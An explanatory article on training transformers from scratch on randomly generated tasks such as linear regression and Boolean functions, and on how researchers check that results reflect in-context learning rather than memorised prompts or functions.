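# Training transformers from scratch on synthetic in-context learning tasks to rule out memorisation

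## In-context learning and the problem of memorisation

In in-context learning, a model uses examples in its input to improve its predictions on a task, while its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) stay unchanged. Large language models are the best-known case. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that receives "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog". The whole input is the prompt. The pairs "maison → house" and "chat → cat" are the context examples, and "chien" is the query, the item whose output the model must predict.

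There are two explanations of how the model gets to "dog". It may infer from the examples how inputs map to outputs, or it may use them only to identify an ability it already acquired in training, in this case translating French. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first task learning and the second task recognition. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described a spectrum between recognising a task already met in training and learning a skill from nothing in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and made in-context learning widely known. They thought that the answer might differ from task to task. They considered unscrambling letters and using a made-up word likely cases of real learning, but wrote that translation must come from training.

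The examples "maison → house, chat → cat" don't contain the English for "chien", so a model that translates it correctly must have learned the word in training. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, went further and argued that examples mostly serve to locate a task among those a model has already learned. On the larger of the two models they tested, a prompt with only the names of the two languages and a colon produced better translations than one with ten examples in OpenAI's format. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that random labels in the context examples barely hurt performance on a range of classification tasks, which would be odd if the model were learning the mapping from those labels.

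Searching the training data for a task is a nearly hopeless way to decide whether a web-trained model memorised it. The web crawl behind GPT-3 came to about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after filtering, and about 7% of the words in the training data were in languages other than English. Brown and colleagues searched it for overlaps with their benchmarks, usually runs of 13 words, and on a quarter of the benchmarks they flagged more than half of the items. But this kind of search finds copied test items, not examples of the same task in other wording. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for such examples in the training text of PaLM, a Google language model that nobody had deliberately given translation examples. They found over 30 million translation pairs across at least 44 languages. Some of the pairs had the language name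 and a colon in front, the layout researchers later used to prompt such models for translations.

Examples of translation are easy to search for in a web corpus, but nobody has a list of all the other tasks it contains examples of. A model also may not settle on one way of answering. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that language models switched back and forth during training between using memorised label meanings and following the flipped labels in the prompt.

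Researchers can rule out memorisation by training on synthetic tasks instead of a web corpus. *Is Attention Required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) describes training a model from scratch so that each training and test example is "a unique learning problem but of a consistent type". A prompt might be "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → ?", where the hidden function multiplies by 2 and the answer is 6. In the next prompt the multiplier might be −0.7, so the answer to the same query is −2.1. Because the answer depends on the hidden function as well as the query, a model that ignores the context examples cannot do well. In the standard experiment, the input x is a list of 20 numbers, the function has a list of 20 multipliers w (its weight vector), and the output is the sum of their products, w·x. A program draws a new w at random for every prompt.

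### Three meanings of memorisation

Lee and colleagues write that such settings rule out memorisation. Whether they do depends on what is meant by "memorisation", which can mean at least three things.

Prompt memorisation means answering by recalling a training prompt that resembles the test prompt. If the training data included "1 → 2.1, 2 → 4.2, 3 → 6.3", a model could match a similar test prompt to it and answer 6.3. The model would need a large store of training prompts and a way to measure similarity, but no representation of a linear function.

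Function memorisation means answering by picking out a function seen in training that fits the context examples. Suppose that all training prompts used one of the multipliers −1, 0.5 and 1.8. Given "1 → 2, 2 → 4" and the query 3, a model that had stored these multipliers would choose 1.8 as the closest and answer 5.4. This possibility is harder to rule out than prompt memorisation because the model does use its prompt. With more context examples it picks the right stored function more reliably, so its error falls as the prompt grows, much as it would if the model were learning the function from the examples. Garg and colleagues therefore consider the two possibilities separately, first stored prompts and then stored weight vectors.

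Knowledge of the task family is information stored in the weights about the whole task distribution, the probability distribution from which each prompt's function is drawn. A model trained on linear functions can learn that outputs are linear in the inputs. It can also learn how large the multipliers tend to be, how noisy the outputs are, or, if true, that most multipliers are zero.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives a precise way to tell function memorisation from knowledge of the task family by defining two ideal Bayesian predictors. Each starts from a prior (a probability for each possible function), updates it on the context examples and averages the predictions of the functions that remain plausible. They differ only in their prior. The "memorizing predictor" has a prior over only the functions seen in training, while the "generalizing predictor" has a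 prior over the full distribution those functions came from. Which of them a network ends up resembling is still a research question, and Turnbull and Simon (2026) study it on the same kind of synthetic regression task in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*.

The design aims to rule out prompt memorisation and function memorisation. It cannot remove knowledge of the task family and is not meant to, because without some assumption about the type of function, a model could infer nothing about the query from a handful of examples. The experiments use "task" to mean a single function, such as one weight vector, which the model has to get from the prompt. Their claims about learning something new hold at that level. The model learned linear regression in general during training, over millions of prompts, so a defender of task recognition could fairly say that it already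 knew the task in this broader sense.

### Transformers, gradient descent and linear regression

The models in these experiments are nearly always transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer passes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers. In a language model each vector stands for a token; in the synthetic experiments it stands for an input, an output or a pair of the two. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It uses three matrices learned in training, Q, K and V. For positions i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the layer computes a score (Qhᵢ)·(Khⱼ). An operation called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Position i receives the sum of the vectors Vhⱼ, each multiplied by its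 share. (The literature calls Qhᵢ a "query" vector, which is unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt.) In most transformers a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

During training, an optimiser changes the transformer's weights to improve its predictions. In-context learning happens at inference, when the weights are frozen and the model computes its output from the prompt in a single pass through the layers. The transformer's weights are different from the weight vector w, which belongs to the hidden function and changes with every prompt.

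Gradient descent is the usual method of training. It starts from some setting of the weights, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The toy prompt shows it at work on a single number. To fit y = wx to the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, start at w = 0 and take half the mean squared error as the quantity to reduce. Its slope at w is (5w − 10)/2, which is −5 at the start. With a step size of 0.2, the first step moves w to 1. The next two steps take it to 1.5 and 1.75, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 2. The prediction for the query 3 goes from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6. For a weight vector and N examples, one step with step size η is

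w ← w − (η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Researchers train the transformer by gradient descent over hundreds of thousands of steps. These experiments drew attention because of the hypothesis that the trained transformer then does something like gradient descent itself. During a single forward pass, with its own weights frozen, it would update an estimate of w that exists only in its activations.

Linear problems can also be solved directly, without iterative steps. Least squares finds the linear fit with the smallest squared error on the examples, which for the toy prompt is (1·2 + 2·4)/(1² + 2²) = 10/5 = 2. When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, many linear fits match the examples exactly. For instance, the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit a single example with input (1, 1) and output 2. In this field, "least squares" then means the exact fit with the smallest weights, here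 (1, 1).

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of w, and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix. In the toy prompt λ = 1 gives 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67, and the prediction for the query drops from 6 to 5. This looks like a worse answer, and for noiseless data it is. If the outputs contain random noise, however, part of any steep fit is probably noise, and shrinking the fit pays off on average. When weights and noise are both Gaussian (bell-shaped around zero), ridge regression is optimal, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. The penalty is thus a piece of knowledge of the task family packed into one number. Two models could see identical context examples and correctly answer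 6 and 5, because one of them trained on clean data and the other on noisy data, and neither would have memorised a function.

### Where the design came from

Training a model to learn is called meta-learning, and researchers commonly trace the idea to work by Schmidhuber in 1987. Usually, an outer procedure tunes an inner learner, for instance by choosing starting weights or a step size that let it do well across many tasks.

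Memorisation was an early problem in meta-learning. If the same images carry the same labels throughout training, a network can store the labels and ignore the examples. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017), which followed a task format from 2016, therefore reshuffled the labels between episodes so that the weights could not slowly learn which label goes with which class. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) formally defined the failure in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. Memorisation is complete when, for a given query and given weights, the prediction carries no information about the context examples. In one of their cases, a network estimates how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard pose. With few objects in training, it can store every standard pose, do well without the examples, and then fail on a new object. They call tasks "mutually-exclusive"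 when no single function can solve them all, which is the case when a new w is drawn for every prompt.

The remaining problem is function memorisation, which is always possible when the set of training tasks is finite. Two papers from 2021 moved to generated data. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) replaced web text with a small synthetic corpus in which a hidden concept ties each document together, and described in-context learning as inferring that concept from the prompt. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the later design. Müller and colleagues drew a function from a chosen prior, generated a dataset from it, hid one output and trained a transformer to predict that output from the rest. They generated new datasets throughout training. Earlier meta-learning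 had mostly used collected data, but Müller and colleagues wrote the prior themselves, so they could in some cases compute the exact Bayesian answer and compare the transformer's prediction with it.

Garg and colleagues brought this approach to the dispute over language models in August 2022. They made the question of whether a model learns from its prompt precise by defining what it means to in-context learn a function class, such as the linear functions in 20 dimensions. A model does so if its average error on the query stays below a chosen bound when the function and the inputs are drawn from stated distributions. They then asked whether they could train a standard transformer from scratch, without any text, to meet this definition.

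In November of that year, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, moved from what such a model can learn to how it learns. They pointed out that in-context learning reduces meta-learning to ordinary supervised training. Researchers no longer specify an inner learning procedure, so if there is one, it is implicit in the trained weights and they have to find it there. The candidates Akyürek and colleagues considered included gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression. A month later, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that the trained transformer's forward pass performs gradient descent on the context examples. They generated a batch of new tasks at every training step, so the model never trained on the same task twice.

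## Generating the tasks and training the model

These experiments need no stored dataset. A short program generates the prompts while training runs, and a single training step looks like this:

1. Draw a function at random from the chosen function class. For linear functions, this means drawing a weight vector w.
2. Draw the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on at random.
3. Compute the function's output for each input.
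4. Lay out the pairs as a sequence of vectors: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on.
5. Run the transformer over the sequence once and read off its prediction for every output.
6. Average the squared errors over the prompt, and then over a batch of prompts that each have their own function.
7. Adjust the transformer's weights slightly to lower this average.
8. Throw the batch away and start again with new functions.

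In step 5 the sequence contains all the answers, but the model cannot look up the one it is predicting, because each position in a GPT-style transformer receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The position of x₃, for example, has access to the first two pairs and to x₃, but not to y₃, which comes one place later. The model also makes a prediction at the position of each output, where it would have to guess the next random input. The program ignores these predictions.

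Suppose that the hidden function doubles its input and the prompt contains 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6. The model makes three predictions, the first of them without any example. If it predicts 0, 3 and 5.5, the squared errors are 4, 1 and 0.25, and the loss for this prompt is their average, 1.75. Garg and colleagues write the general objective as

min_θ E_P [ 1/(k+1) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ ℓ( M_θ(Pⁱ), f(xᵢ₊₁) ) ].

Here M_θ is the transformer with weights θ, and Pⁱ is the part of the prompt with the first i pairs and the next input. The loss ℓ is the squared error, and E_P is the average over random prompts, each with its own function f. Each training step estimates this average from one batch.

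### The linear case in numbers

In their main experiment, Garg and colleagues drew w and all the inputs from N(0, I) in d = 20 dimensions, so each vector's 20 numbers come independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A full prompt has 41 pairs, so the model makes its last prediction from 40 context examples, twice the number of dimensions.

An input has 20 numbers and an output has one, so the program pads the output with zeros to the same length. A learned linear map then turns each vector into 256 numbers, the width of the model. These pass through 12 layers with 8 attention heads each (a head is a separate copy of the attention operation with its own Q, K and V matrices). A learned vector then turns the model's final 256 numbers into one predicted output. The model has 9.5 million weights, which is tiny compared with language models.

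Garg and colleagues trained their transformer with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 prompts. Each of the 32 million prompts used a different function. They switched off dropout, a standard protection against overfitting, because the model never trains on the same input twice. Training took 7 hours on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. With 50 dimensions it took 17 hours, because the prompts grow to 101 pairs. Simpler models need less computing power. For *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer on a MacBook.

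The loss in this set-up never reaches zero, even for a perfect learner. When i is below 20, i examples determine w along only i directions. The unknown directions leave an average squared error of 20 − i, or 1 − i/20 after dividing by the dimension (the normalised error). With 20 or more examples, the error can be zero. A perfect learner's normalised error averages 10.5/41, or about 0.26, over all 41 predictions, while a model that always predicts zero scores 1. A training loss that stays near 1 is a sign that the model isn't learning from its context, and a loss near 0.26 is close to the lowest possible.

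### Choices in the design

Akyürek and colleagues adopted most of these settings but searched for the best model size. Von Oswald and colleagues shrank the model to a single attention layer without softmax, whose weights they could compare with a formula by eye.

| | Garg and colleagues | Akyürek and colleagues | von Oswald and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions in the main experiment | 20 | 8 | 10 |
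| Pairs per prompt | 41 | 40 | 10, plus the query |
| Distribution of inputs | N(0, I) | N(0, I) | uniform between −1 and 1 |
| Distribution of weight vectors | N(0, I) | N(0, I), other variances in noisy runs | N(0, I) |
| Noise in training | none | none, or Gaussian | none |
| Layout | inputs and outputs alternate | inputs and outputs alternate | one vector per pair |
| Loss | every output | every output | query only |
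| Model | 12 layers, 8 heads, width 256 | 16 layers, 4 heads, width 512 | 1 linear self-attention layer, later more |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001, with warm-up | 0.001, or 0.0005 for deeper models |
| Training steps | 500,000 | 500,000 | varied |

The alternating layout is closer to language, where a word and its translation occupy different positions. It also adds a step, because the model has to match each output to its input. Von Oswald and colleagues removed this step by joining each input and its output into one vector, with a zero in place of the query's output. Their hand-built version of gradient descent needs the joined layout.

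Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer attention model without the shortcut, on alternating input and output vectors. Training took about ten times as long as with the shortcut, and the time varied a lot between runs. Shortly before the model's loss fell, the first layer's result at each position began to depend strongly on the next vector in the sequence. They took this as evidence that the first layer had learned to copy each output next to its input. They could not get this model to train with linear attention alone and had to put the softmax back into the first layer.

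Putting each x and its y in one vector also limits the choice of loss. A model asked for y₃ at the position that contains both x₃ and y₃ only has to copy it, so in this simple form the loss can cover only the query. With the alternating layout, one pass yields 41 useful errors per prompt, and the model is trained to predict from every number of examples from 0 to 40. Von Oswald and colleagues made up most of the difference with bigger batches. Their 2,048 prompts give 2,048 errors per step, compared with 64 × 41 = 2,624 for Garg and colleagues.

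If the loss is computed on the query alone, every prompt can contain enough examples to make the problem solvable. Ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions determine w exactly. With fewer examples than dimensions, predictions always involve some guessing, but this is also where learning algorithms differ most. Once there are as many clean examples as dimensions, any method that fits them exactly gives the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues therefore used the ambiguous prompts to see which of the possible fits the model's predictions match.

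Researchers can also use noise to tell algorithms apart, by comparing the model with least squares on clean data and with ridge regression on noisy data. Akyürek and colleagues varied both the noise and the spread of the weights, which changed the ideal ridge penalty, so they could check whether the model's behaviour changed with it. The training data has to include the noise. Garg and colleagues also tested their model on noisy prompts, but they did not expect it to apply the right penalty because they had trained it only on clean data.

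How the functions are supplied matters most for memorisation. Drawing a new function for each prompt is easy and makes repeats practically impossible when the weights are continuous. Some researchers instead use a finite task pool to find out when memorisation returns. A fixed dataset can also be convenient. Kwon and colleagues trained their one-layer model on 6,000 stored prompts, which is fine for studying training speed but would be poorly suited to ruling out memorisation.

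A model that will be tested with 100 context examples should be trained with 100, because it may perform poorly on prompts longer than those it was trained on. Lee and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression with up to 31 context examples. The best of them matched ridge regression at that length, but their error rose quickly on longer prompts. This is unsurprising for GPT-2, which learns a separate marker for each position and has no trained marker for positions beyond the training length. Llama 2, a later design that encodes positions by rotation, also deteriorated.

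### Other types of task

The same eight steps work for any function that a program can draw at random. Garg and colleagues used three classes besides the linear one, all with 20-dimensional inputs. For sparse linear functions, they drew w as before and set all but 3 of its 20 numbers to zero. Least squares is no longer the best method for these functions, so the task tests whether a model learns to use the sparsity.

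Each decision tree makes four checks in a row, each on the sign of one randomly chosen input number, and returns one of 16 random values. Researchers lack a good account of which efficient algorithms work best for trees, so training a transformer might reveal something useful. The third class consists of small neural networks with 100 hidden units and random weights. The natural comparison is a network of the same shape trained by gradient descent on the context examples.

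Associative recall is the simplest task in Lee and colleagues' suite. A program pairs symbols at random to make prompts such as "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b", where the correct answer is 3. The model only has to find the earlier "b" and copy the symbol that followed it, so the task tests whether an architecture can retrieve information from its context.

Gaussian classification replaces numerical outputs with labels, as in the classification tasks people give to language models. Lee and colleagues drew a random centre for each class in 16 dimensions, with coordinates between −1 and 1, and scattered the inputs around the centres with variance 1. The centres change with each prompt, so the labels have no fixed meaning. The classes also overlap. Two typical centres lie about 3.3 apart, so even a classifier given both centres would mislabel roughly one input in twenty. Researchers should therefore compare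 the model's accuracy with that of a good classifier, such as logistic regression, rather than with 100%.

Lee and colleagues also included an image task, adapted from earlier work, that deliberately allows memorisation. In some of its training prompts, the query's class appears three times among the examples, so the model can either infer the label from these examples or recall it from other training prompts. A second class also appears three times, because otherwise the model could answer correctly by choosing the most frequent label.

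Boolean functions take a list of bits and return a single bit. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, chose them partly because it is known from learning theory how many examples are needed to learn many classes of these functions. If a model fails, researchers can then check whether it had enough information. Prompts made of zeros and ones also work as text, so researchers can give the same test to an existing language model.

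Discrete tasks have pitfalls that linear regression lacks. A conjunction is a function such as "bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0". A conjunction of ten such conditions is true for only about one random input in 1,000, so a model that always answers 0 has nearly perfect accuracy. Bhattamishra and colleagues changed the input distribution to balance the answers.

The test functions may not be new either. There are about 23 trillion conjunctions over 28 bits, but only 45 functions that check whether exactly one of two chosen bits out of ten is 1. Each of those 45 would appear many times in training, so success on this class could not rule out that the model had memorised the functions.

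The transformer did barely better than a coin toss on parities, functions that return 1 when an odd number of certain bits are 1. It got 53.7% of answers right after 139 labelled examples, while an ordinary network trained by gradient descent on a dataset of that size reached 100%. The transformer scored 100% on conjunctions and levelled off at around 85 to 91% on some intermediate classes.

Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained models on prompts that open with a teaching sequence, the shortest set of examples consistent with only one function in the class. The transformers reached perfect accuracy right after the teaching sequence, even on sparse parities. On certain tasks a single model learned two methods, using the faster one when the prompt contained a teaching sequence and the slower one otherwise. Designers control which examples a prompt contains as well as how many, and their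 choice of examples can determine whether the model learns the class.

The same method can be used with random formal languages, where sequences have no separate inputs and outputs. The program draws a set of rules, such as which symbols may follow which, and generates several strings that obey them. The model then has to continue with a string from the same language. This is closer to what language models do, but several continuations are often correct, so the researcher has to compare probabilities instead of single answers. The synthetic corpus by Xie and colleagues, in which a hidden concept governs each document, is similar.

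### When training stalls

Training often starts with a long flat stretch in which the loss doesn't fall, followed by a sudden drop. Garg and colleagues trained three models for each number of dimensions, identical except for the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the data. With 10 dimensions there was almost no flat stretch. It grew longer on average as they added dimensions, and its length varied widely between seeds. One run with 30 dimensions was still in the flat stretch after 500,000 steps, as were all three with 50. Von Oswald and colleagues saw the same pattern in a single attention layer, where some of ten runs with different seeds made almost no progress for a long time and then dropped to the same final loss as the others.

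A flat curve is thus weak evidence that a task is beyond the model, so the failure on parities is hard to interpret. Transformers of that size may be unable to carry out a suitable algorithm on ordinary prompts, or training may have stopped before the drop. A researcher who gets a negative result should at least try several seeds, a longer run and an easier version of the task.

Garg and colleagues train with a curriculum, which starts with easy prompts and makes them harder step by step. At first, only 5 of each input's 20 dimensions are nonzero, and a prompt has 11 pairs. The program adds one dimension and two pairs every 2,000 steps, so it reaches the full task after 30,000 steps, 6% of the run. With 20 or more dimensions, the curriculum often produced an accurate model four times faster, and with 50 dimensions, training succeeded only with the curriculum. At 20 dimensions, the final models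 trained with and without it were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts.

With the curriculum, the loss often rises during the early phase because each added dimension makes the outputs larger and is new to the model, so a rise doesn't mean that training has failed. For sparse functions, the program has to place the nonzero weights among the dimensions already in use, since otherwise many functions would return zero for every input. In experiments with a fixed set of prompts, the shortened early versions of those prompts would count as additional prompts, so Garg and colleagues trained those models without a curriculum.

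Von Oswald and colleagues found a simpler remedy for their one-layer model, which trained quickly on all seeds when it had two attention heads instead of one. Adding heads probably doesn't help in harder cases, because the models that stalled at 50 dimensions already had eight per layer.

Another remedy is to mix function classes. Kwon and colleagues attribute this finding to Kim and colleagues (2025) and reproduce it with a GPT-2-style model in 10 dimensions. They trained the model on equal shares of linear functions, sparse linear functions and a slightly nonlinear variant, and the loss dropped sooner than when they trained on any one class alone. Kim and colleagues had suggested that the model spends the flat stretch learning what the tasks have in common, and that several related classes make this common part easier to learn.

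Kwon and colleagues tested the idea mathematically on one layer of linear attention. Instead of different function classes, they used two families of weight vectors that share some directions. In one example, each family covers 8 directions, 4 of them shared, for 12 in total. Each prompt's weight vector w comes from one family or the other, so a shared direction can matter in every prompt, but an unshared one in only half of them. In the comparison run, w comes from all 12 directions at once.

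Each direction i has a strength λᵢ inside the attention layer, and all directions share a scale factor v. During training, λᵢ grows at a rate proportional to

σᵢ · (1 − vλᵢ²) · vλᵢ,

where σᵢ measures how strongly direction i figures in the training tasks. The layer has learned the direction when vλᵢ² = 1. At the start both v and λᵢ are close to zero, so their product is smaller still and almost nothing moves. This is the flat stretch, and its length is inversely proportional to the size of the starting weights.

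σᵢ is twice as large for the shared directions, so they grow first and increase v as they do. Once v is large, the private directions grow quickly too. If the starting weights are ten times smaller, the first stage takes about ten times as long, while the second gets longer only by a fixed amount. When w comes from all 12 directions at once, they all grow together from near zero.

With two families, the slow stage takes approximately (1 + κ)/(1 + √κ) times as long as with one, where κ is the fraction of all directions that the families share. If they share 4 of 12 directions, the ratio is 0.85, a saving of 15%. The saving is largest, about 17%, at κ ≈ 0.17, and is zero if the families share all directions or none.

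Kwon and colleagues derived this result for very long prompts, assuming a particular relation between the growth of shared and private directions. It explains why mixing helps and in which order the model learns, but it doesn't predict how much mixing should help a full transformer. They found the same order in a GPT-2-style model trained on linear and sparse functions together, where the error fell first on the sparse functions and soon after on the linear ones.

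The curriculum may work for a similar reason, since it also lets the model learn a few directions thoroughly before training introduces the rest. It ends on the original task distribution, so least squares remains the right standard for a model trained on clean linear functions. But a model trained on a mixture has to predict several kinds of function, and the best possible predictor for the mixture is usually neither least squares nor ridge regression.

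## Checking that stored prompts and functions cannot explain the result

Memorisation can work even when every function is new, as is the case with continuous weights. This undercuts Lee and colleagues' argument that memorisation is impossible because every prompt poses a new learning problem. Suppose that the functions are y = wx, with the multiplier w drawn from N(0, 1). After 1,000 training prompts, a new multiplier usually lies within 0.002 of one already seen. A model that had stored all 1,000 and used the closest would then answer the query x = 3 to within 0.006.

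Whether recall could explain the result depends on how close the nearest stored prompt or function is to the one being tested. Researchers can calculate this because they chose the task distribution. They work out the lowest error a model could reach by recall alone and compare it with the trained model's error. If the trained model's error is far lower, recall can't explain the result.

### The main result for linear functions

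Garg and colleagues trained their transformer on 32 million linear functions in 20 dimensions and tested it on 1,280 new prompts. Its error stayed close to that of least squares for every number of context examples. At 20 examples, where least squares becomes exact, the transformer's normalised error was 0.02. At 40 examples it was 0.0006, which means the model was typically off by about 0.1 on outputs that are typically about 4.5 in size.

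Two simpler methods did much worse. One averages the outputs of the context examples whose inputs are closest to the query. The other estimates w as the average of yᵢxᵢ, which equals the result of one step of gradient descent from zero with a step size of 1. The second method's normalised error averages 21/k, so it is still about 0.53 with 40 examples.

Garg and colleagues also checked which linear function the model was applying. They kept the context examples fixed and computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which for a linear function is its weight vector. With 20 or more examples, the gradient pointed almost exactly along w, the weight vector of the function that generated the examples. With fewer, it pointed along the part of w that the examples determine.

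### Recalling a similar prompt

Garg and colleagues first argue against memorisation by noting that a prompt's 40 inputs of 20 numbers each form a point in an 800-dimensional space, so the probability of a similar training prompt is "astronomically low". A rough calculation supports this. The squared distance between two random sets of inputs averages 1,600, because each of the 800 numbers contributes 2 on average. The closest of 32 million training prompts would be at a squared distance of about 1,250. That is still about 88% as far away as a random prompt, so its answer would be almost useless.

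This depends on what counts as similar. Rotating w and all the inputs together moves the prompt a long way in this space but doesn't change the correct answer. A model that treated such prompts as equivalent would have more stored prompts that match a new one, but about 610 of the 800 dimensions would remain.

Turnbull and Simon point to a more serious limit of the argument. They study kernel regression, which stores all its training prompts and predicts with a weighted sum of the test prompt's similarities to them, computed by a fixed formula. In one experiment, the functions had 5 dimensions, the prompts had 7 context examples, and all training prompts came from only 16 functions. As the number of training prompts grew, the error on new functions first fell close to that of ridge regression. Their theory predicts that the error rises again with far more prompts, when the method starts to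 reproduce the 16 training functions.

A predictor built entirely from stored prompts can work even if none of them closely resembles the test prompt. Many weak similarities can add up to a simple formula, such as a sum of terms yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query), which also works for functions outside the training set. The argument from 800 dimensions therefore rules out the model copying its answer from one similar prompt, but it doesn't rule out this kind of predictor. Such a predictor can solve new tasks and isn't recalling anything in the usual sense.

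### Recalling a similar function

A model could also ignore the particular inputs and search for a stored weight vector that fits the examples. Garg and colleagues gave this imaginary memoriser every advantage. It stores all the training functions perfectly, and it always picks the one closest to the true w, which a real model would have to work out from the context examples. If it uses a stored vector ŵ in place of w, its squared error on a random query averages |ŵ − w|². Its expected normalised error is therefore

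E_w [ min_ŵ |ŵ − w|² / d ],

where the minimum runs over all stored vectors. They estimated this by simulation. They drew a pool of vectors and 500 new ones, averaged the distance from each new vector to its nearest neighbour in the pool, and repeated the procedure 20 times. With 32 million stored vectors the error was 0.216, and with 10,000 it was 0.505. The transformer's error of 0.0006 is 360 times lower than 0.216. The transformer would also have had trouble storing so many vectors, because they contain 640 million numbers and it has only 9.5 million weights.

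The comparison works only for long prompts. With 10 context examples, even least squares has an error of 0.5, so the hypothetical memoriser would beat it. The transformer's error drops below the memoriser's 0.216 only at about 16 examples. Its errors on shorter prompts also match those of least squares, but the comparison can't rule out recall for those prompts.

A model could also blend stored vectors instead of choosing one. Any 20 linearly independent vectors can be combined to give every possible w, so a large enough pool would not limit which w the model could produce. But to find the right proportions from the context examples, the model would have to solve the regression problem, which means it would be learning the function. Later experiments often use one such blend for comparison, the memorizing predictor, also called the pool-based Bayesian estimator.

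### How the nearest-vector error depends on dimension

The simulation has a simple explanation. Suppose that n stored vectors are scattered around the true w, and that p is the probability density there. A ball of radius r around w has volume Vrᵈ, where V depends only on the dimension d, so it contains about npVrᵈ stored vectors. The nearest one is at roughly the distance where this number reaches 1, which gives

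r² ≈ (npV)^(−2/d).

The error thus falls as n^(−2/d). Storing ten times as many vectors makes the error 100 times smaller in one dimension, but only 21% smaller in 20 dimensions, where the exponent is −1/10.

Garg and colleagues' two figures fit this rule. The larger pool has 32 million vectors, 3,200 times as many as the smaller pool's 10,000, and 3,200^(−1/10) is about 0.446. The rule therefore gives an error of 0.505 × 0.446 ≈ 0.225 for the larger pool, compared with the simulated 0.216.

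Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Gap*, give a version of the rule with its constant for random points in a cube. Applied to Gaussian vectors in 20 dimensions, the same formula gives an error of 1.24 · n^(−1/10), or 0.49 and 0.22 for the two pools, without fitting to the simulation. They also note that the exponent is the same for optimally placed points. A model could therefore gain little by storing carefully chosen vectors.

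Reducing the error from 0.216 to 0.001, a factor of 216, requires 216¹⁰ (about 2 × 10²³) times as many stored vectors, or about 7 × 10³⁰ in total. At 64 new functions per step, training would need about 10²⁹ steps to encounter that many.

The same formula gives estimates for other dimensions:

| Dimensions | Normalised error with the nearest of 32 million stored vectors | Stored vectors needed for an error of 0.001 |
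| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 8 | 0.02 | 6 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.05 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | 0.22 | 10³¹ |
| 50 | 0.55 | 10⁷⁶ |

An error of 0.02 is good evidence against recall in 20 dimensions but no evidence in 8, the dimension Akyürek and colleagues used in their main experiment. In low dimensions, the error must be much smaller to count as evidence.

The relevant dimension, which Perera and colleagues call the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent values that define a function. It can be far smaller than the length of the input. In Garg and colleagues' sparse linear functions, the 3 nonzero weights can be placed in 1,140 ways, so 32 million training functions include about 28,000 for each placement. In three dimensions, 28,000 vectors are enough for the nearest one to have an error below 0.01. The transformer's error on sparse functions with 10 examples was 0.09, so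 the imaginary memoriser would have done better. Garg and colleagues' calculation covered only ordinary linear functions, and it can't rule out function memorisation for the sparse ones.

### Small classes of functions

With discrete functions, the check can fail completely. In associative recall, each prompt has a hidden one-to-one mapping between symbols. Eight symbols allow only 8! = 40,320 such mappings, so 32 million random prompts would include each of them about 800 times. Even if every test prompt were a new sequence, its mapping would have appeared in training. Lee and colleagues used 20, 30 or 40 symbols. Twenty symbols allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ mappings, far more than the 12.8 million prompts their models trained on.

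A small class of functions makes memorisation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The transformer that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained failed even on a class of 45 parities.

A large class of functions doesn't guarantee that the test functions are new either, because some may come up much more often than others. *Boolformer* (2023) tests this directly. Boolformer is a transformer that receives the inputs and outputs of a Boolean function and writes a logical formula for it. There are 65,536 functions of four bits, fewer than the number of training examples, so the model might memorise them. There are about 4.3 billion functions of five bits, but some of these could still be memorised, because the program that generates the training data builds random formulas and then simplifies them, which makes some functions far more common than others.

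To test for memorisation, the Boolformer researchers drew up to 100 different functions from the generator for each number of bits and counted how often each one appeared among 300,000 training examples. The average count fell exponentially with the number of bits, reaching zero only at seven. Since the model was still accurate on functions of ten bits, they ruled out memorisation.

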